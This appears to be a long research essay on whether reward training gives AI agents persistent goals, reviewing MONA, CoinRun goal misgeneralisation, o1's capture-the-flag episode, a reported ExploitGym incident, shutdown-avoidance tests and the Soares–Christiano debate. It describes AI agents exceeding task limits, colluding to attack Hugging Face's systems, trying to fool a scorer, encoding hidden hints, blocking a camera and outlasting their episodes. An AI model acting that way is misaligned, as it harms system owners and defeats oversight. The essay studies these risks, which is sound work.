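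A long-term goal might arise even if it doesn't improve the model's performance in training. Goals don't come with time limits by default, so a model that gets five minutes for each maths problem might learn the goal "solve this problem", which a solution in the sixth minute would also satisfy. A model may also measure time in words or clicks, which don't correspond to any particular date. Or it may start with various habits and impulses about collecting gold coins, then conclude on reflection that its goal is to have as many coins as possible for all time. Nate Soares's account of the danger includes a similar stage of reflection.

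One reason for doubt is that training penalizes such a goal whenever it takes effort away from the task. If the model spends its five minutes writing an open letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century, it gets no reward. Developers can test for such a goal by offering the model fewer coins now in exchange for more after the episode, and training against models that accept. This works best before the model understands that it is in training. Once it understands this, a model with the longer-term goal might take the coins now so that training doesn't change its goal.

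Carlsmith also doubts that reflection reliably leads to long-term goals. Many people never organise their goals into a system, and those who do often choose short-term ones. He worries that AI safety researchers who care about the very distant future may be assuming that other minds would come to care about it too.

Training may also produce a long-term goal because having one improves performance. Suppose a model is meant to help people with science but has learned to satisfy its own curiosity within the episode. It loses reward whenever its curiosity conflicts with helping. If it instead wanted to satisfy its curiosity over years, it might work out that it should earn high rewards now, so that it survives training with its curiosity intact and can explore later. Its score would rise, and training would strengthen the longer-term goal.

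The small steps of gradient descent make it hard to extend a model's goals further into the future, just as they make it hard to learn a search procedure. If a model is curious about the next ten minutes, extending that curiosity to eleven gives it no reason to behave better now. Carlsmith compares this to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. No tiny change to his brain's connections seems likely to make him care mainly about the distant future. Changing only the goal may not be enough either, because goals, habits and skills may be too closely mixed. An animal lover who takes a job on a factory farm to fund animal charities would probably do the work less well than someone who enjoys it.

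Carlsmith doesn't rule out this route. Intuitions about what small changes can achieve are unreliable, as they were for people who thought eyes could not have evolved. A weak long-term drive might also appear by chance and then grow because it happens to raise the reward. Still, the first route seems easier to me because it requires only that training fails to remove a longer-term goal, whereas the second requires a series of small changes that each raise the reward.

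### From 100 days to 10,000

Developers can train a model on 100-day tasks, but they can't wait 10,000 days, or 27 years, for each result. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, nevertheless expects that a model trained on the shorter tasks could plan over the longer span, because many methods that work for 100 days also work for 10,000. He gives these examples:

- **Gather resources and decide later.** The model gets money and other flexible influence today, then tomorrow follows the best policy for the remaining 99 days. With 9,999 days left, today's action is the same. A shop manager with this method might spend most of the 27 years accumulating money and influence.
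- **Repeat a short-term prediction.** The model predicts tomorrow, then the day after from that, and so on. As in the earlier 100-step task, 99.9 per cent reliability per day gives a 90 per cent chance of no errors in 100 days, but over 10,000 days the chance is only 0.005 per cent. To get back to 90 per cent, the model needs about a hundredth as many errors per day. A model with this method could look far ahead but would often have to correct its plans.
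- **Reason from general facts.** The rule that rent is due every month applies to month 300 as well as to month 3. A model that reasons this way could take on a longer task without new training, but any mistake in its assumptions would carry over too.
- **Plan in larger units.** A model that has learned to group days into weeks, and then to plan in weeks, might use the same procedure for months and years. If each unit is ten times as long as the last, 100 days takes two levels above the day and 10,000 takes four. The planning horizon could therefore grow a hundredfold with only two more uses of a familiar procedure.

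Christiano adds that training on gradually longer tasks, say three seconds, then 30 seconds, then five minutes, would weed out the methods that don't extend to longer ones.

Christiano worries about what these methods would be used for. With any of the four, the model may spend 27 years pursuing a goal closely related to the one it learned over 100 days. If training scored the shop on recorded profit, the model may aim for recorded profit over the longer period too, even if false accounts are the easiest way to raise it. Christiano treats this as a rough guide to how models may behave, and would not rely on it when designing a safe system.

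These examples explain how a model could handle a 10,000-day task if it had one, but not why a model with a 100-day task would try to affect what happens on day 101. Whether it would depends on its goal horizon.

### Training on one step at a time

Developers could instead shorten the reward horizon on purpose. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a way to do this at Google DeepMind without producing a model that acts only for the moment. Their target is multi-step reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward through a series of actions that the designers would not want. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In each situation $s$, training favours the action $a$ with the largest value of

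$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later. In the shop, Monday's order would earn Monday's profit plus a manager's forecast of its future benefit. The order's actual effect on Friday's profit would not change Monday's credit, as it would in ordinary training. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call the manager's contribution "foresight-via-reward" and the ordinary kind "foresight-via-optimization".

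In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. The tests were rewarded for being valid and correct, regardless of how much they covered, and the program was rewarded for passing them. Ordinary training reinforces writing easy tests because they make the second reward easier to earn. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model responded to a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA-trained model wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned a lower reward in training but did better on tests it had not written.

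In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1, so the best possible average without nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. After ordinary training, the model scored almost perfectly because it had learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its score fell sharply. The MONA-trained model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

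The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, varied the horizon, which is how many future steps count in training. An agent on a four-by-four grid is meant to push only one box into a hole, but it earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent pushes in one box in 6 steps, it earns 0.94. If it blocks the camera first and pushes in both boxes in 20 steps, it earns 1.80. Training that counts only the next few steps leaves out the second box's reward when it evaluates the early moves. With accurate approval, one-step training produced the intended behaviour, and longer horizons made blocking the camera more common. With less accurate approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

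A shorter planning horizon isn't always safer or less effective. Farquhar and colleagues built a small decision problem in which looking one step ahead earns 91 points and looking two steps ahead loses 91, because the path that looks better over two steps ends badly.

### What the overseer adds and leaves out

MONA's results depend heavily on how the overseer judges actions. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The model in training soon learned to hint at nationality again, because the fixed copy responded to the hints. The overseer has to base approval on whether an action looks useful, without checking what the action leads to.

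In a small follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) used the released results to confirm the original comparison, then trained agents with overseers that had learned from examples.

| Training | Blocked the camera | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that seldom completes the task has had little chance to learn the more complicated hack. Heath also attributes the low score to too little training. His runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment.

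Even with a good overseer, MONA gives up some performance. In the loan experiment this was intended, because the missing 0.6 points came from using nationality. But training with MONA also loses good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder. An overseer who shared that view would have given the move low approval, and its later success would not have corrected this.

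A MONA model can still outperform its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval accurately measures how well an expert would do from the next situation onwards, a perfectly trained MONA model does at least as well as the expert. It can improve on each of the expert's moves as long as the expert would know how to continue. If the overseer judges long-term value perfectly, MONA loses no performance. They still advised against using MONA for the systems of 2025, because they thought monitoring and fixing reward hacks would usually be enough.

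MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In some runs of the coding experiment, the model wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test. MONA doesn't ensure that the model's goals match its reward, either. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model with different goals might choose a step now that commits it to pursuing them later. Training would not encourage this, but it might not remove it.

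Rewarding a model based on an overseer's forecasts could even favour longer-term goals. Carlsmith points out that if developers reward actions now for seeming likely to increase a company's long-term profit, the model that scores best may be one that aims at long-term profit. With MONA, a manager who approves orders expected to help the shop next year rewards a model for predicting next year's sales. A model with the goal of helping the shop succeed next year would choose many of the same orders, so approval alone may not reveal whether a model has that goal.

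## Does means-end reasoning learned on bounded tasks carry over to open-ended action?

If the model that ran the simulated shop for 100 days were moved to a real business, what it learned could carry over in three ways. Writers often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

| What carries over | How it might look in the shop model |
|---|---|
| Skill at new tasks | Someone asks it to run a warehouse, and it does this well |
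| A wider choice of means | Someone asks it to keep the shop in flour, and it breaks into the mill's computer to move the order up the queue |
| Pursuit of new ends | Nobody asks for anything, and it starts to gather money and influence |

A model could run a warehouse well using only the methods its owner allows. A model that breaks into a mill's computer may have no goal beyond getting the flour it was asked to get. So we can learn little about whether a model would hack from a high score on an unfamiliar test. If it did hack, we would still know little about what it would do once it had the flour.

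### From maths to other tasks

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a 14-billion-weight language model, Qwen3-14B-Base, only on maths, using about 47,000 examples, and then tested it on other subjects. One version learned from a reward for correct answers. Another learned by supervised tuning, imitating correct worked solutions written by a larger model. Of the versions trained by imitation, the table shows the one that wrote out its reasoning at length.

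| Test | Before training | Imitation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Conversational questions (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

The planning test is the closest to means-end reasoning. Both versions improved greatly on it, and the imitation version did slightly better, so the result doesn't show that reward teaches planning better than imitation does. The base model's score of 10.7 is also so low that it may have failed partly because it presented its answers badly.

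Reward training stood out because it did little damage to models' other abilities. Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 existing models and found that those trained with reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other abilities, while those trained by imitation often lost some. They think this is because reward training changes a model less. When they asked for a resignation email, the base model would have ranked only 14 tokens differently in the reward-trained model's reply, compared with 158 in the reply from the model trained by imitation. The latter had learned to use "wait" and "hmm" heavily, even in this task.

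The reward-trained model learned from its own attempts, while the imitating model learned from another model's writing, so the damage may come more from copying unfamiliar text than from the absence of a reward.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) separates the questions a model trains on from the way its answers are scored. Training on ordinary chat, scored by a reward model (a network trained to rate answers), improved maths and coding nearly as much as training on maths with an answer checker. But on open-ended questions, the gains from training with an answer checker soon levelled off whatever the prompts, and further gains required a reward model.

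If practice at chat improves maths almost as much as practice at maths, much of the improvement probably comes from drawing out abilities the model already had, which fits Yue and colleagues' view of reward training. "Open-ended" also has a narrower meaning in the study comparing chat and maths practice: questions with no single right answer. The models replied once, without extended reasoning, and had no tools to misuse or long task to carry out.

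### Reaching the wrong place skilfully

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

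The agent was still skilled on the new levels but didn't pursue the intended goal. Ngo and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, as opposed to capability misgeneralisation, in which a policy becomes incompetent in unfamiliar situations. They point out that the usual remedies for incompetence can make the results of a wrong goal worse. For example, an agent that predicts monsters more accurately will reach the wrong place more often.

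How often such an agent gets the coin is a poor measure of its goal, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent got the coin 55.5 per cent of the time, and the standard trained agent got it only 3.6 percentage points more often. Even that difference might come from the trained agent being better at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues therefore compared their agents with a policy for which the coin was invisible.

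They also found that the problem shrank greatly when just 2 per cent of training levels had randomly placed coins. Suppose an agent that ignores the coin hits it about half the time in those levels. Ignoring it then loses 0.02 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.1 points per level on average, or 1 per cent of the maximum score of 10. That difference was enough to change what the agents learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each training level, and those agents then found coins anywhere. So even modest variety in training can help a great deal if it separates the intended goal from its substitute.

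Other kinds of variety don't help. The original levels all differed, which made the agent very good at getting through them, but none of them taught it to pursue the coin. In a maze experiment by the same researchers, the reward in training was a yellow line, which left open whether colour or shape mattered. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the agent went for the gem 89 per cent of the time.

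These experiments don't show that the agents planned, since a strong habit of moving right would produce the same behaviour in CoinRun. The agents also didn't start pursuing power or anything like it. They came closest to adopting a new end in Langosco and colleagues' experiment with surplus keys, where the agent collected keys, which had been a useful means, even when it didn't need them.

### When the target fails to start

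In a capture-the-flag exercise, the player breaks into a computer to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. When OpenAI tested its model o1 on such exercises in 2024, one target failed to start. The model found that it could reach the system running the exercise, and used that system to start a copy of the target that output the flag.

o1 chose from a wider range of means here, but its end, getting the flag, was the one in the instructions. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, stress that o1 was trained to solve generic puzzles, not to hack. They conclude that "driven" behaviour comes automatically with this kind of training.

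A single episode can't support a claim that broad. A competent engineer would also restart a broken machine, and the model could have learned to do so from the many examples of such advice in human writing. To show that reward on puzzles produced the behaviour, researchers would have to give the model the same broken exercise before and after its reward training, and check that the training contained no similar exercises. The episode does show that a model may act outside the limits that the people who set its task assumed.

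### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a much larger set of security tests using the ExploitGym benchmark. Each agent had to use one specified flaw in a program to obtain a flag. The instructions ruled out other methods, and the agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with one another.

About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, with a researcher from Redwood Research. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

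In its technical report, OpenAI traces much of the behaviour to tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that could reason for longer also took part more often. This is what we would expect from means-end reasoning. An agent has little to gain from looking for another method while the permitted one works, but when that method fails, a persistent agent keeps searching more widely.

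The two reports differ on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks, as Fortune (2026) also reported in July. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand the scorer, the program that would mark their work. The agents had already found a way to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check the record of their actions and reject flags obtained that way, so they were trying to learn how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

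METR had AI assistants classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. An agent could have more than one motive.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

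Most agents had both of the top two motives, so the accounts differ less than they seem to. METR did not have time to check this sorting closely, and it warns that its AI assistants made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. I still find METR's reading more convincing because it explains why the attack continued when agents already had a way to produce their flags.

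On either reading, the agents were trying to get a pass. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which is true of the goals the designers had in mind. Solving a task and getting a pass usually go together, like the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun. When a task is impossible, an agent can only get a pass without solving it, and most of the agents in METR's sample tried to do so. Unlike the CoinRun agent, they could describe the difference. METR found that they recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway.

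### Open-ended means for a bounded end

In much of the incident, the agents seem to have used open-ended means to reach a bounded end. They gained access to systems that could have served many purposes, but mostly used that access to look for ways to pass ExploitGym. One of the main coordinators had pursued a possible connection between Hugging Face's systems and the test's target programs. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to abandon the effort, although its run may simply have ended. An agent seeking access for its own sake would have had no reason to stop because that connection was missing.

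Another agent prepared an experiment that would send information about the scorer to the other agents. Shortly before submitting its work, it estimated that the experiment had a less than 5 per cent chance of helping and a more than 20 per cent chance of ruining its own task. It deleted the experiment, as an agent would if it put its own result first.

Other agents gave up their own chance of passing so that the group could learn something. Some also left small programs to report on the scorer after their own runs had ended, when they could no longer benefit. In the terms used for the shop, their goal horizon extended beyond their own episode.

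An agent may need very little concern for others to make such a sacrifice. Suppose it has a 2 per cent chance of passing, and its experiment would end that chance but raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. The group gains three passes on average and the agent loses 0.02 of one, so an agent that valued another's pass at more than 1/150 of its own would run the experiment. The agents that volunteered often thought their own chances were close to zero, and one of them wrote "Sacrifice rational" in its reasoning. Others also pressured them to volunteer.

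OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and thinks this habit spread to improvised channels. METR adds that agents may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. Either explanation would account for the sacrifices without a lasting goal, but both suggest it is too simple to say that each agent was only trying to pass its own task. The agents' shared goal was still bounded, since it concerned one benchmark, but none of them had been given that goal.

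### What training had already rewarded

OpenAI's review found that the models had sometimes earned reward in training by going outside their tasks, so the incident isn't a clean test of whether models do this when training never rewarded it. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a positive reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website offered no way to set the time, so the agent took control of the machine and changed the time directly.

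This kind of probing became more common during one of the research model's training runs. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply.

The earlier toy case, in which training strengthens a habit in proportion to $A - B$, explains why broken tasks have this effect. Suppose going outside the task succeeds 5 per cent of the time and leaves no time for the intended method. On a task that the intended method solves 80 per cent of the time, $A - B$ is 0.05 − 0.80 = −0.75, so training weakens the habit. On a broken task, which the intended method can't solve, $A - B$ is +0.05. If the agent can't tell the two sorts of task apart, training strengthens the habit only when more than about 94 per cent of tasks are broken. If it can, it can learn to go outside the task only when the task is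 broken, and even a few broken tasks are enough to strengthen that habit.

An agent whose metacognition lets it notice that it is stuck can ask for help or look for a way around the rules. A reward for the final result doesn't distinguish between these responses unless asking for help is sometimes rewarded.

OpenAI can still argue that the learning carried over. The agents in the timestamp and software tasks were not attacking Hugging Face, and the models applied what they had learned to a new target on a much larger scale. But the carry-over was from tasks where agents departed slightly from the limits to one where they departed much further, not from tasks completed strictly within their limits.

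### Do models take up new ends?

Testing for new ends means checking whether a model pursues something like resources or survival when its task gives it little reason to. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the same 76 written scenarios to 16 copies of the language model OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different points in its training. The scenarios gave the model openings to avoid shutdown, hack other systems, copy itself, hide unwanted behaviour, pretend to be aligned or deceive. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each response from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as instrumental.

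| Stage of training | Responses that counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating good answers | 19 of 76 | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 29 of 76 | 38.2% |
| Reward training, step 50 | 29 of 76 | 38.2% |
| Reward training, step 200 | 35 of 76 | 46.1% |
| Reward training, step 800 | 17 of 76 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 9 of 76 | 11.8% |

The share rose and then fell below its starting point, whereas it should have risen throughout if reward for correct answers steadily taught the model to seek convergent instrumental subgoals. Ten of the 16 extra responses at the peak had also appeared before reward training began. The peak may be partly chance, since the copies of the model saved just before and after it, at steps 175 and 275, scored 34.2 and 38.2 per cent.

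The evidence for the overall fall is stronger. Between the first copy and the last, the model stopped giving instrumental responses in 13 scenarios and started giving them in three. If training had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that reward training may have narrowed the model's responses to the kinds of reasoning that the answer checker rewards.

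The test has weaknesses. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 69 per cent of responses on average and 55 per cent at the peak, which is close to the 50 per cent expected from coin tosses. The average score fell less sharply than the share, from 0.30 to 0.22. Responses were also limited to 1,024 tokens. Reward training often makes a model's reasoning longer, so some of the later responses may have hit the limit before they reached a plan.

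More importantly, the test measures what a model writes about an imagined situation. A model may describe how to avoid shutdown because the scenario invites it to, or omit plans it would carry out. OLMo's reward training also used problems with checkable answers, where gathering resources or staying in operation couldn't raise the score. The result is good evidence that such training doesn't inevitably make models write about these subgoals, at least in this family of models. It doesn't show what happens when training includes long tasks with tools, where extra access can earn reward.

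### Prompts, imitation and personas

Instructions have a large effect on such behaviour. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often agents compromise systems during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software it uses for customers could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. This is a strong reason not to treat the July figures as typical of ordinary use.

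However, suppressing a behaviour with a prompt doesn't explain where the behaviour came from. A hundredfold reduction also wouldn't be enough at scale. If one in ten agents attacked other systems without the customer instructions, one in 1,000 might still do so with them, or ten in a deployment of 10,000.

Alparslan and colleagues tested for a subtler effect of prompts by labelling whether each scenario used openly harmful language, served a good cause or presented people as obstacles. Together, these features explained about 15 per cent of the variation in scores, and the effect of harmful language changed direction from one copy of the model to another. The wording stayed the same throughout, so it can't by itself explain the rise and fall.

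Imitation explains more, because human writing contains hackers, conspiracies and machines that refuse to be switched off, and a model that has learned to continue such stories can produce them on request. OLMo-3 gave instrumental responses to a quarter of the scenarios before it received any reward. Imitation fits the OpenAI case less well, because out-of-bounds probing became more common during a training run that rewarded it. The models may have learned such probing from text, as they probably learned to use the word "wait", but reward seems to have strengthened it.

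A third explanation is that a model trained to cheat learns to act like the kind of character who cheats. Researchers had already found that training on something narrow, such as insecure code, can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking to test whether cheating on coding tasks spreads in the same way. The model scored zero on the main test of misaligned behaviour, as did a version trained without the cheating. But an internal feature that the paper calls a "toxic persona" was more active in the model trained to cheat, and the paper reports that reward hacking led to some misaligned behaviour.

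This supports a weak version of the persona explanation. Learning to cheat changed the model in ways that go beyond coding, but did not make it generally malicious. GPT-4o learned from examples of cheating here, and a model that discovers cheats on its own while training on reward might change either more or less than GPT-4o did.

A model acting out a malicious character should be deceptive towards anyone, while a model using deception as a means should deceive only where that helps with its task. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents aimed their attempts to falsify records at the automated scorer. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers, and in the cases METR examined, the agents' written reasoning about changing records always concerned the scorer. This favours means-end reasoning over a general tendency to deceive, although the agents may not have expected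 people to look.

An experiment could test more directly whether an agent is pursuing a bounded end or a new one. Researchers could wait until an agent in a simulated network has gained extra access, then tell it that it has passed the task and give it more time. If the access was only a means of passing, the agent should stop using it. If the agent kept the access, hid it or tried to gain more, the researchers would have to find out whether it doubted the message, was following a habit or was pursuing an end that passing did not achieve.

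## Does the ability to finish long tasks bring goals of its own?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face's systems kept looking for ways to pass their test after the permitted method had failed. In his 2023 essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Nate Soares had argued that any system good at long tasks will be persistent like this, and that such persistence is already a form of wanting. He was replying to people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want much and asked when those who had predicted goal-driven AI would change their minds.

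When Soares was writing, language models were bad at long tasks such as large, original engineering projects or book series with a lot of foreshadowing. They also rarely acted as if they wanted things. He thinks these are more or less the same fact, so he expects models to act more as if they want things as they get better at long tasks.

### Getting past the next obstacle

Soares starts from the fact that the world is large, only partly visible and full of surprises. A long project will go wrong in ways nobody foresaw, and nobody can write down a response to every surprise in advance. If a project has 20 points at which any of three things might happen, a complete plan needs $3^{20}$ branches, or about 3.5 billion. Soares adds that a surprising experimental result often forces a scientist to rethink the whole problem, which isn't feasible to do beforehand for every possible result. The system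 therefore has to work out its response when the surprise comes.

After dealing with the surprise, the agent also has to return to its original target. If it starts pursuing something else after each obstacle, it won't reliably reach any target. Small lapses add up, like the errors in the earlier 100-step task. To get past 100 obstacles half the time, an agent needs a 99.3 per cent chance of returning to its target after each one.

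A system that shows this pattern wants things in the behaviourist sense, whatever causes the pattern inside it. In an example Soares borrows from Yudkowsky, we wouldn't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. A chess program wants checkmate in this limited sense if it wins however its opponent plays. Soares treats wanting as a matter of degree, and admits that its link with long tasks seems almost tautological to him.

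He also claims, with less argument, that although the system has to pursue some target persistently, this needn't be the target that its developers trained it on or asked for. His example is human evolution, which favoured people who left more descendants. The invention of birth control showed that people had never been aiming at descendants as such.

In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that persistence helps even when the model's target is slightly wrong. Suppose training rewards the shop model for profit. A version that persistently pursues sales might make a profit of 80, while one that aims at profit but gives up at the first difficulty makes 30. Training will favour the persistent version, and its mistake may not show until it discovers that it can sell far more by selling at a loss.

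Yudkowsky and Soares are unsure how much persistence particular problems require. They allow that an AI with good intuitions about drugs might cure Alzheimer's disease without much persistence, but they think curing ageing would take a dogged and strategic system.

Soares concludes that a system which excels at removing obstacles will treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle. Whether it does depends on what else the system wants. A later reviewer of Soares's essay accepts that persistence and the ability to finish long tasks go together, but lists three ways to avoid the danger. The system might also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to override its other aim. Its developers might be able to design that aim so that it never gives the system a reason to betray them. Or people could decide not to build systems that pursue long-term goals on their own.

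### Answering for any X

Paul Christiano objects that a system can be good at answering "Which action would maximize the expected amount of X?" without wanting X. To test whether it wants X, we can ask it the same question about Y. If it is just as helpful with Y, it is probably using general knowledge about which actions lead to which outcomes. Someone could finish a long task by asking the system again after every obstacle and carrying out each answer.

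Christiano agrees that language models already find ways round obstacles when asked to. But in that case people can change what the model "wants" by changing the prompt. Arguments about AI risk depend on a kind of wanting that people can't control or test for, and Christiano thinks Soares's argument switches from the first meaning of "want" to the second.

Soares had already argued against relying on an "oracle", a system that only gives advice. An oracle can't list the winning moves at the start of a chess game, because there are too many possible replies, so someone has to run it again after each move. He thinks the system that picks each next step is then the one people have to make safe, and that calling it an oracle is falsely reassuring. A critic answered that asking many times doesn't seem importantly different from asking once. Asking repeatedly makes the whole arrangement persistent,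 but that doesn't imply that the model inside it has a lasting aim.

The same critic described a six-month project in which a person reviews each hour of the AI's work and rates how useful it looks for the project. The AI might learn to want good ratings, or something else that matters only within the hour, and the project could still succeed. MONA trains models in much the same way. Another participant, who also doubted that long tasks require dangerous wanting, conceded that there would be less reason for reassurance if most of an AI's ability came from reinforcement learning instead of imitation and hand-built software. Developers have made much more use of reward training since 2023, so this concession matters more now.

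Christiano, by contrast, thinks a system that earns high reward in a wide variety of situations is particularly likely to want reward. It might instead want something that consistently accompanied reward during training, or something that earning reward consistently helped it get. He expects this tendency to grow as models become more generally competent, and sees no special connection to task length. If he is right, training on a million varied one-minute tasks could also produce lasting wants.

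He also asked for an example of a task that AI couldn't do until it wanted things. He suspected that Soares would still be making this argument after AI had made research and development ten times faster.

Alex Turner gave a 70 per cent chance that by 1 December 2025 AI would write novels that blinded judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookstore. He was 85 per cent confident that, if this happened, systems about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Together, these figures imply about a 60 per cent chance of such novels from a tool-like system. Turner expected most of the planning and persistence of AI agents in practice to come from the software around the model, which would prompt it to plan, criticise the plan, act and then review the results.

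The date has passed, but the second half of the prediction is hard to judge because Turner had no agreed test for "tool-like". He suggested settling it by a bet or by polling researchers. One reply was that most of the disagreement is about how to tell a tool from an agent, and that scientists are many discoveries away from doing so precisely.

### Who sets the target

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, replied that a system which wants whatever its prompt tells it to want still wants something. He agreed that such a system would be very safe if people could see and control its aims. But Soares had claimed only that ability at long tasks goes with wanting, not that the wanting must be hidden or uncontrollable. Kokotajlo would settle that claim first and then ask whether people will be able to see and control what future systems want. He doubts they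 will be able to once the systems have had a lot of reinforcement learning, and hopes developers can build systems whose written reasoning honestly shows their aims.

Christiano then suggested a simpler message, that language-model agents already want things, that they are becoming more capable, and that it would be increasingly frightening if they wanted something contrary to what people want. Kokotajlo said this was almost exactly what he already told people. Much of their disagreement is therefore about the word "want". They still leave open whether someone outside the system sets its target each time or the target persists when the instructions change.

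| What happens | A model that takes its target from the current instruction | A model whose target persists |
|---|---|---|
| The mill can't deliver flour | Finds another supplier | Finds another supplier |
| The owner decides to close the shop | Sells off the stock | Tries to keep the shop open |
| Nobody gives any instructions | Waits | Goes on building up the shop |

Success on long tasks measures only the first row, where the models behave alike. To tell which sort they have, researchers would have to change the instruction halfway through a task and count how many later actions still serve the old one. They could also compare models of similar overall ability, some trained on many short tasks and others on fewer long ones. If Soares is right, the models that do better on long tasks should show stronger behaviourist wanting, while Christiano would expect little difference.

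A model that takes its target from an instruction can still be dangerous while the instruction stands. A participant in the discussion pointed out that an agent pursuing X may be dangerous even if we could ask it for Y instead. For example, the shop model could resist being switched off simply because the flour it is waiting for hasn't arrived.

The answer also depends on which system we are describing. We can see a language model as a tool and still see the model together with its software as an agent with a target, so Turner's expectation about software and Kokotajlo's point about wanting can both be true of one product. An engineer can read and change a target in the software, but if training has put the target in the model's weights, new instructions may not remove it.

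### A goal for each context

*Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished dialogue between two researchers, sets out a view between these positions. Here, a consequentialist is a system that uses means-end reasoning. One researcher distinguishes a system that pursues the same goal in every context from one that is good at pursuing goals but whose goal, if it has one, depends on the context. This researcher thinks high ability requires only context-dependent goals, and that a fixed goal is much more obviously dangerous than these.

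Their main example is an AI that carries out a six-month research project in machine learning. It has to identify an objective, divide it into parts, test ideas and change its plans. It could also break into a server to get more GPUs, the chips such research runs on. The first researcher thinks the AI might know how to do this and never consider it, because it would have learned to combine research habits in new ways, and breaking into servers might not be one of those habits. A system can also plan more in some activities than in others. For example, it might look several moves ahead in chess but choose jokes by repeating ones it has read, without considering their effect.

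The second researcher replies that research is full of gaps in knowledge, so an AI that can do it must have learned, over thousands of varied cases, to notice what it lacks and look for ways to get it. The researcher claims they could find more than ten steps in any truly novel project that differ more from the training data than the search for GPUs does. If the AI's general habits are good enough for those steps, they should be good enough for finding GPUs too. Stored solutions help least when an obstacle is completely new, so an AI that handles new obstacles well must be doing something close to real planning.

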